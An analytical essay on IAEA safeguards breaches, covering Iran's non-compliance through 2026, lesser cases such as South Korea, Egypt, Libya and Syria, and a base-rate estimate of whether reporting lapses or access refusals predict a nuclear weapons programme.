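On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site, has published what it presents as the text of a later IAEA report. According to that text, the Board based its finding on Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared sites. The finding was thus mainly about old, concealed work. The more dangerous material was the declared stock of about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency had been able to measure until then.

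A plant that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has done nearly all the work needed to reach the 90 per cent normally used in weapons. Iran's 440 kilograms of this uranium contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as a significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the stock further. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, gave the same figure but added that it did not mean Iran had a weapon.

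Israel attacked on 13 June, the day after the finding, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Iran had just declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the attacks began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. In Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Reuters reports that inspectors have never been inside.

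Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July 2025. In September Grossi and Araghchi agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared that agreement void on 20 November. By then the old UN sanctions had come back into force.

A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war, which left the nuclear programme to further talks. Grossi said Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). The fighting had not fully stopped by mid-November, when JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported an American strike on an Iranian missile site and Iranian drones over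 Bahrain.

The Board demanded access and information about the stockpile in June 2026, and on 9 September it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China, which had supported the 2006 referral, voted against this one. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can each veto any action.

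On 13 November the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted any declared material, according to the Hürriyet Daily News. Nobody had shown that the 440 kilograms had gone to a weapon, but inspectors had not measured it for more than 17 months, although the agency's guidelines call for a check every month. In the previous few months they had visited only the Bushehr power reactor, in September.

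The Board met again on 18 November, and Western governments pressed Iran to let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster allied with Iran, reported a joint statement by Iran, China and Russia that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats had ended (*Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

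In peacetime, an access refusal on this scale would be strong evidence that Iran was hiding something forbidden. It is weaker evidence now, because a state that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to keep its uranium's location secret. Iran says that inspectors' information could help its enemies choose targets, and Iraq's experience in the 1990s gives that fear some basis. But a government that was moving the uranium to a secret plant would give the same explanation. In either case, Iran remains bound by its safeguards agreement, which has no provision for suspension during a war.

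### Why the outcome can no longer settle the argument

The attacks have made it harder to tell what Iran's early breaches predicted. If Iran never builds a bomb, it may never have meant to, or Israel and the United States may have destroyed its means of doing so. If it does build one, it may be completing a plan from the 1980s, or it may have decided to only after two wars and the killing of its leader. Either outcome would now be weaker evidence than before June 2025, when a bomb would have strongly supported the staged reading and continued restraint would have supported the hedge.

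Iranian politicians are openly discussing leaving the NPT. According to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian news report, the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, has called for Iran to withdraw and revise its defence doctrine to deter attacks. On 23 November the chairman of parliament's national security commission said that members had drafted withdrawal bills and could pass them quickly once the state's leaders decided to leave (TASS, *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). A foreign ministry spokesman said that the leaders had made no such decision and that Iran was meeting its obligations while it remained a member (Vestnik Kavkaza). Withdrawal would follow North Korea's route, but the Iranians who favour it mostly cite the attacks, which happened more than twenty years after the centrifuge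 tests.

Evidence from before the strikes could still help decide between the two readings. Documents or testimony showing that Iran had secretly restarted weapon design before June 2025 would make the case that it was building a bomb in stages much stronger. A full record of 2009 to 2025 with no such work would favour the view that it was hedging.

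## Safeguards breaches that did not lead to a bomb

Histories of nuclear cheating focus on Iraq, North Korea and Iran. Several other states hid nuclear material from inspectors but never built a weapon, and many more only filed reports late. Nobody can tell how often a breach is a false alarm without counting these cases too.

### Eight cases before the Board

The table lists the eight cases that Olli Heinonen counted for UNIDIR and adds later events in Iran and Syria. The "broader conclusion" in the last column is the agency's yearly finding that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It is the best result a state can get from the agency, which draws this conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol.

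| State | What was found | Who disclosed it | What the Board did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret enrichment and weapons work | Inspectors with special UN powers, 1991 | Found non-compliance in 1991 and told the Security Council | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
| Romania | Laboratory reprocessing in 1985 | A new government, 1992 | Chair noted non-compliance; Security Council told for information only | Broader conclusion from 2004 |
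| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | IAEA inspectors, 1992 | Found non-compliance in 1993 and told the Security Council | Nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iran | Undeclared enrichment, conversion and plutonium work | An exiled opposition group, then inspectors, 2002–03 | Found non-compliance in 2005 and 2025; told the Security Council in 2006 and 2026 | No known bomb; outcome open |
| Libya | Secret enrichment programme and weapon design documents | The Libyan government, 2003 | Found non-compliance in 2004; Security Council told for information only | Programme removed; broader conclusion from 2008 |
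| South Korea | Laboratory enrichment and plutonium separation | The South Korean government, 2004, after inspectors' questions | Expressed serious concern; no report to the Security Council | Broader conclusion from 2007 |
| Egypt | Undeclared uranium, thorium and experiments | IAEA analysts, 2004 | Noted concern; no report to the Security Council | IAEA closed the questions in its statement for 2008 |
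| Syria | Secret reactor | Outside information, after Israel bombed the site in 2007 | Found non-compliance in 2011 and told the Security Council | IAEA confirmed the reactor in 2026 |

Of the eight states, only North Korea has built a bomb, as far as anyone knows. But Heinonen counts Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria as states that were developing nuclear weapons, so most of the eight breaches were part of a weapons program. The breaches in Romania, South Korea and Egypt may not have been. We can't calculate a base rate from this list, because the agency sends the Board a special report only on breaches it considers serious enough.

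### South Korea

South Korea tried to acquire nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019) notes that the country gave up under American pressure. On 23 August 2004 its government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier. It made the disclosure along with its first declaration under an Additional Protocol, which had come into force that February.

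The scientists had used lasers tuned to strip an electron from atoms of uranium-235 in a hot vapour, so that an electric field could pull those atoms out. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The average enrichment was 10.2 per cent and the highest was 77 per cent.

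At the average enrichment level, the product contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. Critics paid more attention to the 77 per cent enrichment, which is not far below weapons grade. David Albright concluded that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons", according to Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009).

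The plutonium work began earlier, in 1981, when scientists irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium for 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul, producing about 0.7 grams of plutonium. In April and May 1982 they dissolved the uranium and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea believes the resulting solution contained less than 40 milligrams. Its records of the material were false, which is worse than filing late. The inventory of 31 May 1982 still listed the uranium as being in the reactor, and the following year South Korea reported it to the IAEA as discarded and never irradiated.

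Iraq secretly produced a few grams of plutonium as part of a serious effort to build a bomb. South Korea secretly produced a smaller amount and did not go on to build a bomb. Hidden plutonium work is therefore a weaker sign of a weapons programme than Iraq's example alone would suggest.

Heinonen classes South Korea among the states that reported themselves, which is generous because inspectors found evidence of its plutonium experiment first. In November 1997, they found two particles containing plutonium at the Seoul reactor. They treated the result with caution because the sampling technique was new, but in December 1999 they asked for an explanation, and South Korea admitted nothing. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. The agency asked again, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment on 31 March 2004.

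South Korea was no more forthcoming about the lasers. The agency asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but would not let them take samples, and it kept insisting that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Even the August declaration was incomplete. Inspectors later found some undeclared production of uranium metal, of which South Korea had made about 154 kilograms in the 1980s. In October the government disclosed a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981, again in answer to a question. The experiment had raised the share of uranium-235 only to 0.72 per cent, barely above the natural level.

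The agency had requested the laser centre visits as a voluntary measure, so South Korea probably had the right to refuse them. It had no such excuse for the false statements, unless the officials who made them didn't know the truth. The government said only the institute's president had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists and grew out of a project to separate isotopes of other elements. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the South Korean institute did not tell its ministry until June 2004 and seems to have thought the amounts were small enough to hide.

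The timing supports the government's account. South Korea signed the Additional Protocol in June 1999, about seven months before the laser experiments, and later brought it into force. A government with a secret enrichment programme would have had good reason to put that off. The account is less convincing for the plutonium work, because scientists did it only a few years after the country abandoned its weapons programme.

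South Korea cooperated after it confessed. Inspectors interviewed the scientists, took samples and sealed the dismantled equipment, and they found no sign that the experiments had continued. The agency drew the broader conclusion for South Korea every year from 2007 through 2018, the last year Heinonen covers.

### Egypt and Romania

Egypt's breaches came to light partly because its own scientists had written about them. In 2004 the IAEA found published documents that pointed to nuclear material and facilities Egypt had never reported. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists the unreported items: 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds, and fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. Between 1990 and 2003 Egyptian scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them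 in undeclared laboratories.

Egypt said it had been unclear about its duties when small research quantities were involved. Pierre Goldschmidt, Heinonen's predecessor as head of the agency's safeguards department, calls this a weak excuse, and he is right that publishing an experiment doesn't replace declaring it. But a state hiding a weapons programme would probably not have let its scientists publish parts of it. Goldschmidt himself saw no indication of military involvement. In its statement for 2008, the agency found Egypt's explanations consistent with its own evidence and closed the matter. Egypt has no Additional Protocol, so it cannot receive the broader conclusion.

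In May 1992 Romania's new government reported that scientists had carried out undeclared laboratory experiments in reprocessing in December 1985, under the former communist regime. It asked the agency for a special inspection, the kind North Korea refused the following February. Romania's is the only one of the eight cases in which inspectors successfully used their power to conduct special inspections.

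It is hard to say whether Romania was a false alarm. Nicolae Ceaușescu, its communist ruler, claimed in 1989 that the country had the technical ability to make nuclear weapons, and a revolution removed him that December. Romania's good record since then is evidence about his successors' intentions, so it doesn't show what he intended.

### Uneven verdicts

Goldschmidt argues that South Korea and Egypt were plainly non-compliant and that the Board should have made that finding. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, had reported that Iran and Libya were in breach of their obligation to comply, while South Korea and Egypt had "failed to report" material and activities as required. Goldschmidt sees no legal difference between the two descriptions, but the Board formally found Iran and Libya non-compliant and adopted no resolution on South Korea or Egypt.

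Politics helped South Korea. In November 2004 the Board had not yet ruled on Iran's much more serious violations, and South Korea was taking part in the talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. According to Global Issues, South Korean diplomats pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report. Iran later cited the inconsistent treatment to argue that its own referral to the Security Council had no legal basis.

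The Board also had better reasons for leniency. South Korea and Egypt had used small quantities, corrected their records and cooperated with inspectors. Goldschmidt accepts that both cases differed greatly from Iran's, and he did not ask for sanctions. He wanted the Board to record the non-compliance and report it to the Security Council for information only, as it had with Libya. He also proposed that any special report on a state should count as a report of non-compliance unless the report stated otherwise, which would leave the Board less room to treat friends and rivals differently.

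The Board's leniency also skews its record. Every state in Heinonen's list that received a formal resolution of non-compliance had a secret programme with a suspected or known link to weapons. Because the Board did not pass such resolutions in milder cases, anyone who counted only the resolutions would conclude that safeguards breaches almost always point to a bomb effort.

### Libya and Syria

Libya and Syria never built a bomb either, but their breaches weren't false alarms. In both countries, the first breach outsiders learned about was the secret programme itself.

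Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear programme, after months of talks with Britain and the United States. Two months earlier, Western governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, so it was already under some pressure to disclose the programme. Libya had worked on enrichment for more than a decade while its safeguards agreement was in force. According to Kerr, it had imported nuclear material, centrifuge components and weapon design information, but never acquired the ability to make a weapon.

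Exposure ended Libya's programme. American and British officials helped to remove the documents and equipment, and Libya gave inspectors more access than its agreements required. Goldschmidt notes that the finding of non-compliance brought no punishment. The United States stopped applying a major sanctions law to Libya in April 2004, and by January 2008 Libya had a seat on the Security Council. Someone who knew only the size of Libya's violation would have expected a much worse outcome.

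Syria, by contrast, restricted inspections after its exposure. Israel bombed a building near Deir el-Zour in eastern Syria in September 2007, and the agency learned the following year that it might have been a reactor. Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, but refused access to other suspected locations. Goldschmidt reports that Syria cleared and landscaped ground and removed large containers shortly after the agency asked for access. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. The Board found Syria non-compliant, but the Security Council passed no resolution.

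The answer came only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. According to Cadena 3's *Siria intentó desarrollar un reactor nuclear durante el gobierno de Bashar Assad*, the new government wrote to the agency on 17 July 2026 about an undeclared site and invited inspectors there. The inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal and linked three other locations to the reactor, one of them intended for reprocessing. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) adds that Assad's government had concealed a fuel fabrication plant.

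Rafael Grossi said the reactor had lacked only its fuel. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports that 55 tonnes of the uranium were in fuel rods, roughly a full load for a reactor like North Korea's at Yongbyon. Grossi said the reactor would have been very efficient at producing material for weapons, but he stopped short of calling the programme clearly military. Syrian officials deny that it was military, according to Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* (2026). Their denial is hard to reconcile with the planned reprocessing, because Syria had no nuclear power stations with fuel to recycle.

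On 9 September 2026 the Board removed Syria's non-compliance from its agenda. *Syria welcomes decision adopted by IAEA Board of Governors* (Eyon, 2026), an article from the Syrian state news agency, describes the decision as unanimous.

### How common ordinary lapses are

The cases that reach the Board are a tiny fraction of all safeguards lapses. The IAEA describes the rest in an annual implementation report that normally goes only to its member states, but somebody leaked the report for 2012. Goldschmidt (2013), in *Serious Deficiencies Exposed by Latest IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report*, gives these figures for states with an Additional Protocol in force:

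- 22 states filed none of the declarations that the protocol required that year, and 16 of them had never filed even their first one.
- 24 more left out some of their declarations.
- Another 53 filed some declarations late.

That makes 99 states, more than two-thirds of all those with a protocol. The agency also found that 71 states did not respond on time to its requests for information or clarification. If lateness were a strong sign of a bomb programme, we would expect dozens of countries to have been close to one.

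Most of these lapses probably came from weak administration. According to the leaked report, some states had not yet set up an authority to account for their nuclear material, and other authorities lacked staff, technical skill or independence from the operators they supervised. Georgia, Jamaica and Latvia were among the poor performers, and nobody seriously suspects them of building a bomb.

The IAEA is still far from being able to clear every state. It reported that 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force in 2024, but it drew the broader conclusion for only 75 of them. By mid-2025 it had stopped drawing any conclusion about states that still used an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, which excuses countries with little or no nuclear material from most routine duties. The Board had authorised a replacement text in 2005. If a country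 with hardly any nuclear material has not adopted the new text after twenty years, the most likely reason is that nobody in its government thinks the matter important.

### Goldschmidt's warning

Goldschmidt worried much more about how some states treated inspectors. In 2012 several states had delayed access to a site, limited inspectors' work there or restricted environmental sampling. He called such restrictions, if they lacked reasonable justification, "by far the most important indicators" that a state might be hiding something. He said the agency had met them in North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria before finding each state non-compliant. He added in a footnote that it had also met them in South Korea.

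The footnote matters because the four states in the main text all had serious secret programmes. South Korea is one example of obstruction by a state with no known weapons programme at the time. The leaked report did not name the states that had restricted access in 2012. Goldschmidt wanted the agency to identify those that did so deliberately and without good reason, which would have let outsiders follow what those states did later.

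The timing of access refusals also limits what they can predict. South Korea turned inspectors away in 2002 and 2003, after its laser experiments had ended. Syria did so from 2008, after Israel had destroyed its reactor. In both cases the refusals were a sign that the state had hidden nuclear work, but neither state went on to build a bomb.

Goldschmidt also called for closer scrutiny of Brazil, Egypt, Syria and Thailand. All four had significant nuclear activities, had no Additional Protocol, and had submitted accounting reports more than forty days late.

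| State | Reports over 40 days late in 2012 | Share of reports due | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | More than 180 | 18% | No public evidence of a weapons programme since |
| Egypt | 20 | 4% | No public evidence of a weapons programme since |
| Syria | 2 | 100% | Inspectors confirmed in 2026 that it had built a secret reactor before 2007 |
| Thailand | 16 | 81% | No public evidence of a weapons programme since; Additional Protocol in force from 2017 |

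The percentages are misleading without the number of reports each country owed. Brazil had to submit about 1,000 reports and Thailand only about 20, so a single overworked office could account for Thailand's 81 per cent. Syria's 100 per cent came from two reports, due in the second year of a civil war.

Syria is the only one of the four where later discoveries justified the suspicion, and its late reports had little to do with that. The Board had already found it non-compliant in 2011, based on the bombed building, uranium particles and other evidence. Thailand had the next worst record for lateness, yet it later accepted the Additional Protocol and, in 2018, ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests. Goldschmidt had asked only for scrutiny, which takes little effort, so his request would have been reasonable even if he expected most of the four to be innocent.

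## Which features of a breach carried information

A breach helps to predict a major defection only if future defectors commit it more often than other parties do. The table compares the cases by what outsiders could have seen and what followed. It adds an older case, Germany's evasion of the disarmament terms in the 1919 Versailles Treaty. Where outsiders saw no minor breach beforehand, the next three columns describe the major breach instead. "Stake" is a rough judgement of how much the breach mattered to the party.

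| Case | Visible minor breach first? | Concealed? | Served the banned capability? | Response when caught | Stake | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany under Versailles | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Complied as little as possible | Large: military recovery | Open rearmament, 1935 | Right, under a new government |
| Soviet biological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Denied it until 1992 | Large | Vast secret programme | Miss |
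| Krasnoyarsk radar | Yes | Purpose disguised | Slightly at most | Denied it, then demolished the radar | Small: a cheaper site | No nationwide defence | False alarm |
| RS-24 missile | Yes | No | Yes: extra warheads | Agreed on a red box | Large: warhead numbers | Russia kept to the treaty's limits | False alarm |
| 9M729 missile | Doubtful: lapses under other treaties | Yes | Yes | Denied it | Large | INF Treaty ended | Miss |
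| New START inspections | Yes | No | Could have hidden it | Kept inspectors out | Unclear | No known breakout before expiry | False alarm |
| Iraq before 1991 | No | Yes | Yes | Admitted it in stages | Large | War ended the programme | Miss |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Yes | Yes | Until about 1996 | Disclosed piecemeal | Large: regime survival | No stockpiles found | False alarm by 2003 |
| North Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused access | Large: regime survival | Nuclear test, 2006 | Right |
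| Iran | Yes | Until 2003, mostly | Yes | Admitted it in stages | Large | No known bomb | Undecided |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Very slightly | Denied it, then corrected it | Apparently small | No bomb | False alarm |
| Egypt | Yes | Partly | Very slightly | Corrected it | Apparently small | No bomb | False alarm |
| Romania | Yes | Until 1992 | Very slightly | New government disclosed it | Unclear | No bomb | Undecided |
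| Libya | No | Yes | Yes | Gave up the programme | Moderate | No bomb | Miss |
| Syria | No | Yes | Yes | Restricted access | Probably large | Israel bombed the reactor | Miss |

Seven of the fifteen cases involved a major defection. A visible minor breach preceded the defection in only two, Germany and North Korea, and North Korea had probably begun its secret plutonium work before anyone found the discrepancy. Some of the other classifications are also debatable. The RS-24 counts as a false alarm, even though nobody raised an alarm at the time, because an analyst who treated the breach as a warning of major defection would have been wrong. Iraq's obstruction was a sound warning in 1991 but misleading by 2003.

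Germany is the clearest case of small evasions that came before open rearmament. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Koch and colleagues describe how the army kept its forbidden general staff under the name of the Troops Office, the arms firm Krupp designed tanks that it called tractors, and almost a thousand German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained secretly in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors reported continuing breaches in December 1924, but their governments disbanded the inspection commissions early in 1927 with most of those breaches unresolved. No single evasion had much military effect, but together they gave a later army its designs and many of its trained men. Hitler took power in 1933, expanded the secret work, and in March 1935 renounced the limits and announced an army of 500,000. An analyst who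 had predicted this from the breaches of the 1920s would have been right, but partly by luck. The breaches showed that the army wanted to rearm and was acquiring the means, but the outcome also depended on who governed Germany in 1935, which no one could have learned from the breaches. Koch and colleagues think that a democratic government, however nationalist, would probably not have dared to discard the treaty so abruptly.

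### A rough estimate from real figures

Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria probably ran nuclear weapons programmes while they were members of the NPT. The treaty has about 180 members without nuclear weapons, so the base rate is 5 in 180, or about 3 per cent. The best available figure for ordinary lapses comes from the leaked safeguards report that Goldschmidt analysed. In 2012, 71 states, or about 40 per cent of 180, failed to answer the IAEA's requests for information on time.

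If all five states with programmes had reporting lapses, and so did 40 per cent of the other 175, then 75 states had lapses and 5 of them had programmes. A lapse would raise the chance of a programme from about 3 per cent to about 7 per cent, with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. That result depends on several assumptions:

- It mixes years. The figure of 71 covers only 2012, while the five programmes ran at different times from the 1970s onwards. Over a period that long, far more than 40 per cent of innocent states must have missed at least one deadline. If the true share was 80 per cent, a lapse would leave the chance at about 3 per cent, barely above the base rate.
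- It counts secret nuclear work as a reporting lapse. That is correct in law, but nobody could have used such a lapse as a warning before discovering it. Iraq's visible record before 1991 was clean.
- It assumes that the 71 states were typical of the innocent majority. The leaked report didn't name them, and some of the five may have been among them.
- It treats all states and all lapses alike, although a country with reactors owes many more reports than one without.
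- It accepts a count of five programmes. Kaplow counts nine NPT members with weapons programmes between 1968 and 2010, apparently because he includes South Korea, Taiwan, Romania and Yugoslavia. With nine, the base rate is 5 per cent and a lapse raises it to about 12 per cent.

Estimating how much information access refusal carried takes one more assumption, because nobody has published the share of innocent states that turn inspectors away. The leaked report said only that "several" states restricted access in 2012. If "several" means four to nine, the share is roughly 2 to 5 per cent. Goldschmidt's account implies that four of the five states with programmes restricted access before the Board found them non-compliant. The exception is Iraq, which let inspectors into its declared sites before 1991.

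| Sign | Assumed share of innocent states | Among the 5 | Among the other 175 | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a programme with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting lapse | 40% | 5 | 70 | 2.5 | About 7% |
| Reporting lapse | 80% | 5 | 140 | 1.25 | About 3% |
| Access refusal | 2% | 4 | 3 or 4 | 40 | About 53% |
| Access refusal | 5% | 4 | About 9 | 16 | About 31% |
| Access refusal | 10% | 4 | 17 or 18 | 8 | About 19% |

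Even if one innocent state in ten refuses access, a refusal is a much better sign of a secret programme than a lapse is. Both sets of figures also ignore the order of events, which makes the sign look more predictive than it is. Syria, for example, turned inspectors away after Israel had destroyed its reactor. The estimate therefore gives the chance that a state has or once had a secret programme, not the chance that it will start or finish one.

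The kind of lapse also matters. According to Kaplow, only 55 per cent of NPT members had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force in 1995. Some of the rest had only just joined, but many were years late. All five states in the estimate had agreements in force by 1995. An analyst who treated a missing agreement as the warning sign that year would have suspected dozens of harmless countries and missed all five.

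The IAEA could make late reports more informative by finding out whether a state is unable or unwilling to file on time. Its advisory service for countries with weak nuclear accounting authorities carried out eleven missions between 2004 and the end of 2009. In 2013, Goldschmidt knew of no public mention of any since. He wanted the agency to encourage these countries to request a mission and to record it when they did not. A state that accepts help and then files on time was probably just short of staff. Refusing help would be a little more suspicious, although pride or cost could also explain it.

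### Testing the signs against the cases

Concealment shows that a party understands the rule and expects trouble if others find out. Russia arranged its tests of the 9M729 so that each could pass as legal, and the missile was probably a major defection. But South Korea used false records to keep its plutonium experiment secret for two decades, and it never built a bomb. Concealment is therefore a fairly good sign that a breach was deliberate rather than careless, but a poor guide to how large the hidden activity is, because officials hide embarrassments as well as weapons. Open breaches can be serious too. North Korea openly expelled inspectors and then made plutonium from the fuel they had been monitoring.

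Whether a breach has an ordinary explanation is a better test of how worrying it is than whether it could help to make the banned weapon. North Korea's undeclared plutonium supports the weapon test, since its first bombs needed plutonium, but the Krasnoyarsk radar counts against it. The treaty's negotiators feared large radars more than any other part of a missile defence, yet this one had no known connection with a plan to build such a defence. It had an ordinary use, early warning, and the cost of building on permafrost explained its illegal site. Syria's reactor had no comparable explanation. Judging whether an ordinary purpose explains a breach takes technical detail that outsiders often lack, and some willingness to believe the explanation. American analysts lacked that willingness when Iraq said that its aluminium tubes were for rockets.

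Refusing access to inspectors was a good indicator of major defection in Syria, which kept inspectors away from 2008 and turned out to have been hiding the remains of a nuclear programme. It was a poor indicator under New START, when Russia shut out American inspectors for more than three years without any known breakout. A refusal is most informative when the state has no other reason to fear visitors, such as a war or old crimes it wants to keep hidden. Consent can also mislead, as it did when Iraq admitted inspectors but let them see only a few buildings.

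States that disclosed and corrected their breaches mostly behaved well afterwards. Libya surrendered its equipment, South Korea let inspectors interview its scientists, and neither is known to have resumed the work. The Soviet Union is the main counterexample, since it admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation while it was running the biological weapons programme. Admitting a breach of one treaty is weak evidence of compliance with another. A correction is stronger evidence when it requires a sacrifice and other governments can check it. Russia's red box required almost no sacrifice. Iraq made a real correction at great sacrifice when it destroyed its weapons in 1991, but this was nearly useless as evidence because Iraq did it in secret.

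A change of leaders can make evidence from past breaches obsolete. The new governments of Romania and Syria reported what their predecessors had hidden, and Gorbachev gave up a radar that earlier Soviet leaders had approved. In Germany, by contrast, the modest breaches of the 1920s understated the danger from the government that followed. A new leader may also change nothing. In North Korea, power passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, and the nuclear programme continued. The effect seems to depend on whether the new leaders need the old policy to maintain their own position. Equipment and skills outlast governments, so a breach can remain good evidence of what a country is able to do even when it is no longer good evidence of what its leaders want.

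### Stakes, duress and commitment

Koch and colleagues look more at the violator than at the breach. They asked the same twelve questions about four cases: Germany under Versailles, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and North Korea. They conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat, that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to accept, and that unequal stakes may matter most. In three of the four cases, they argue, the violator cared much more about cheating than the other parties cared about stopping it.

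Kaplow provides some independent support for the first conclusion, because his data include the many states that did not cheat. On a 21-point scale from strong autocracy to strong democracy, each point towards democracy was associated with about 40 per cent lower odds of a nuclear weapons programme, with other factors held constant. The effect is large, but it comes from only nine violators. Because it concerns the state and not the breach, it helps an analyst set the base rate but not interpret a late report or a refused visit. It is also only a tendency, since the German government that tolerated the evasions of the 1920s was a democracy.

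The evidence on duress is mixed. Germany in 1919 and Iraq in 1991 both accepted terms under threat and resisted them from the start. But the victors of 1945 also imposed disarmament on Germany and Japan, and both countries came to accept it. Koch and colleagues attribute the difference to the completeness of the 1945 defeat, which left no old leadership in place to organise evasion. Free consent did not guarantee compliance either. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention voluntarily, but it was expanding its weapons programme at about the same time.

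The explanation from unequal stakes fits North Korea well. Its leaders apparently thought that their survival depended on nuclear weapons, and no penalty that other governments were willing to impose outweighed that. Iraq fits badly, although Koch and colleagues count it as supporting evidence. Saddam Hussein also thought his regime was at risk, and he obstructed inspectors for years, but Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons. An analyst who focused on the high stakes would have explained the obstruction correctly but made the wrong forecast. The reasoning can also be circular, because observers often infer how much a government values a weapon from what it sacrifices to get it, and then use that value to explain the sacrifice.

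Podvig and Woolf studied disputes between Washington and Moscow and reached a different conclusion. They say "the primary factor" in whether a dispute is settled is the parties' commitment to arms control as a way of dealing with their security problems. Both governments had that commitment when they settled the radar and RS-24 disputes, but by 2019 neither was in a position to defend the INF Treaty.

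Commitment and stakes overlap, because a government is committed to a treaty when keeping it is worth more than breaking it. But Podvig and Woolf add that the accuser's commitment matters as much as the violator's, a point Koch and colleagues mostly leave out. An observer who studied only Russia could not have predicted that the United States would overlook the RS-24. Their finding is less useful for forecasting because commitment is easiest to recognise after a dispute has ended. Before then, an analyst has to rely on indirect signs, such as whether a government has publicly asked to leave the treaty or is negotiating others like it. Gorbachev wanted START, so he had a reason to give up the radar. Russia had been complaining about the INF Treaty for years before the United States accused it of a violation.

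### Does past compliance predict later compliance?

Kaplow's study is the closest thing to a statistical test. It covers NPT members without nuclear weapons from 1968 to 2010, with up to 5,662 observations, one for each country in each year. He tested whether a rise in the number of members with secret weapons programmes over the previous three years made a given state more likely to have a programme of its own.

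Kaplow found that worsening compliance among treaty members went with a higher chance of a nuclear weapons programme, but almost entirely in states already at high risk because of factors such as rivalries, recent wars and nuclear skills. For those states, moving from a slightly improving trend to a slightly worsening one went with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the chance of a programme. For most members, the trend made very little difference. As Kaplow describes it, the measure seems to count the state's own programme along with everyone else's, which would build part of the correlation into the data. The result held when he counted only violators outside the state's region, so that overlap does not explain all of it.

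He also found that the treaty's record had no clear effect until about a quarter of its members accepted full inspections. This makes sense, because a period without discovered violations is reassuring only if someone could have discovered them.

Kaplow's finding concerns how one country's major violation affects other countries, and his study does not show whether a state's own small breaches predict a large one. He deliberately excluded minor infractions, such as late safeguards agreements and late notice of new facilities, and counted only weapons programmes as violations. His calculations did account for how many years each state had gone without a programme, which is closer to the question, but the paper does not print the results for that factor.

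### The trouble with studying known violators

Most writing on the subject starts from countries that cheated. A short Hoover Institution commentary, written while the 2015 deal with Iran was still a proposal, calls the history of arms control agreements "the history of violations". Its examples include Germany's secret arms work in the Soviet Union, North Korea, and Athens, which tore down its walls after losing to Sparta and was rebuilding them within about a decade. It concludes that the record gives little reason for optimism about Iran. Yet it also notes that nearly every country had joined the NPT, and the members it links to secret nuclear work are Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria. Those five are about 3 per cent of the membership. The commentary does not cover the other 97 per cent, so its examples cannot show how likely a member is to cheat.

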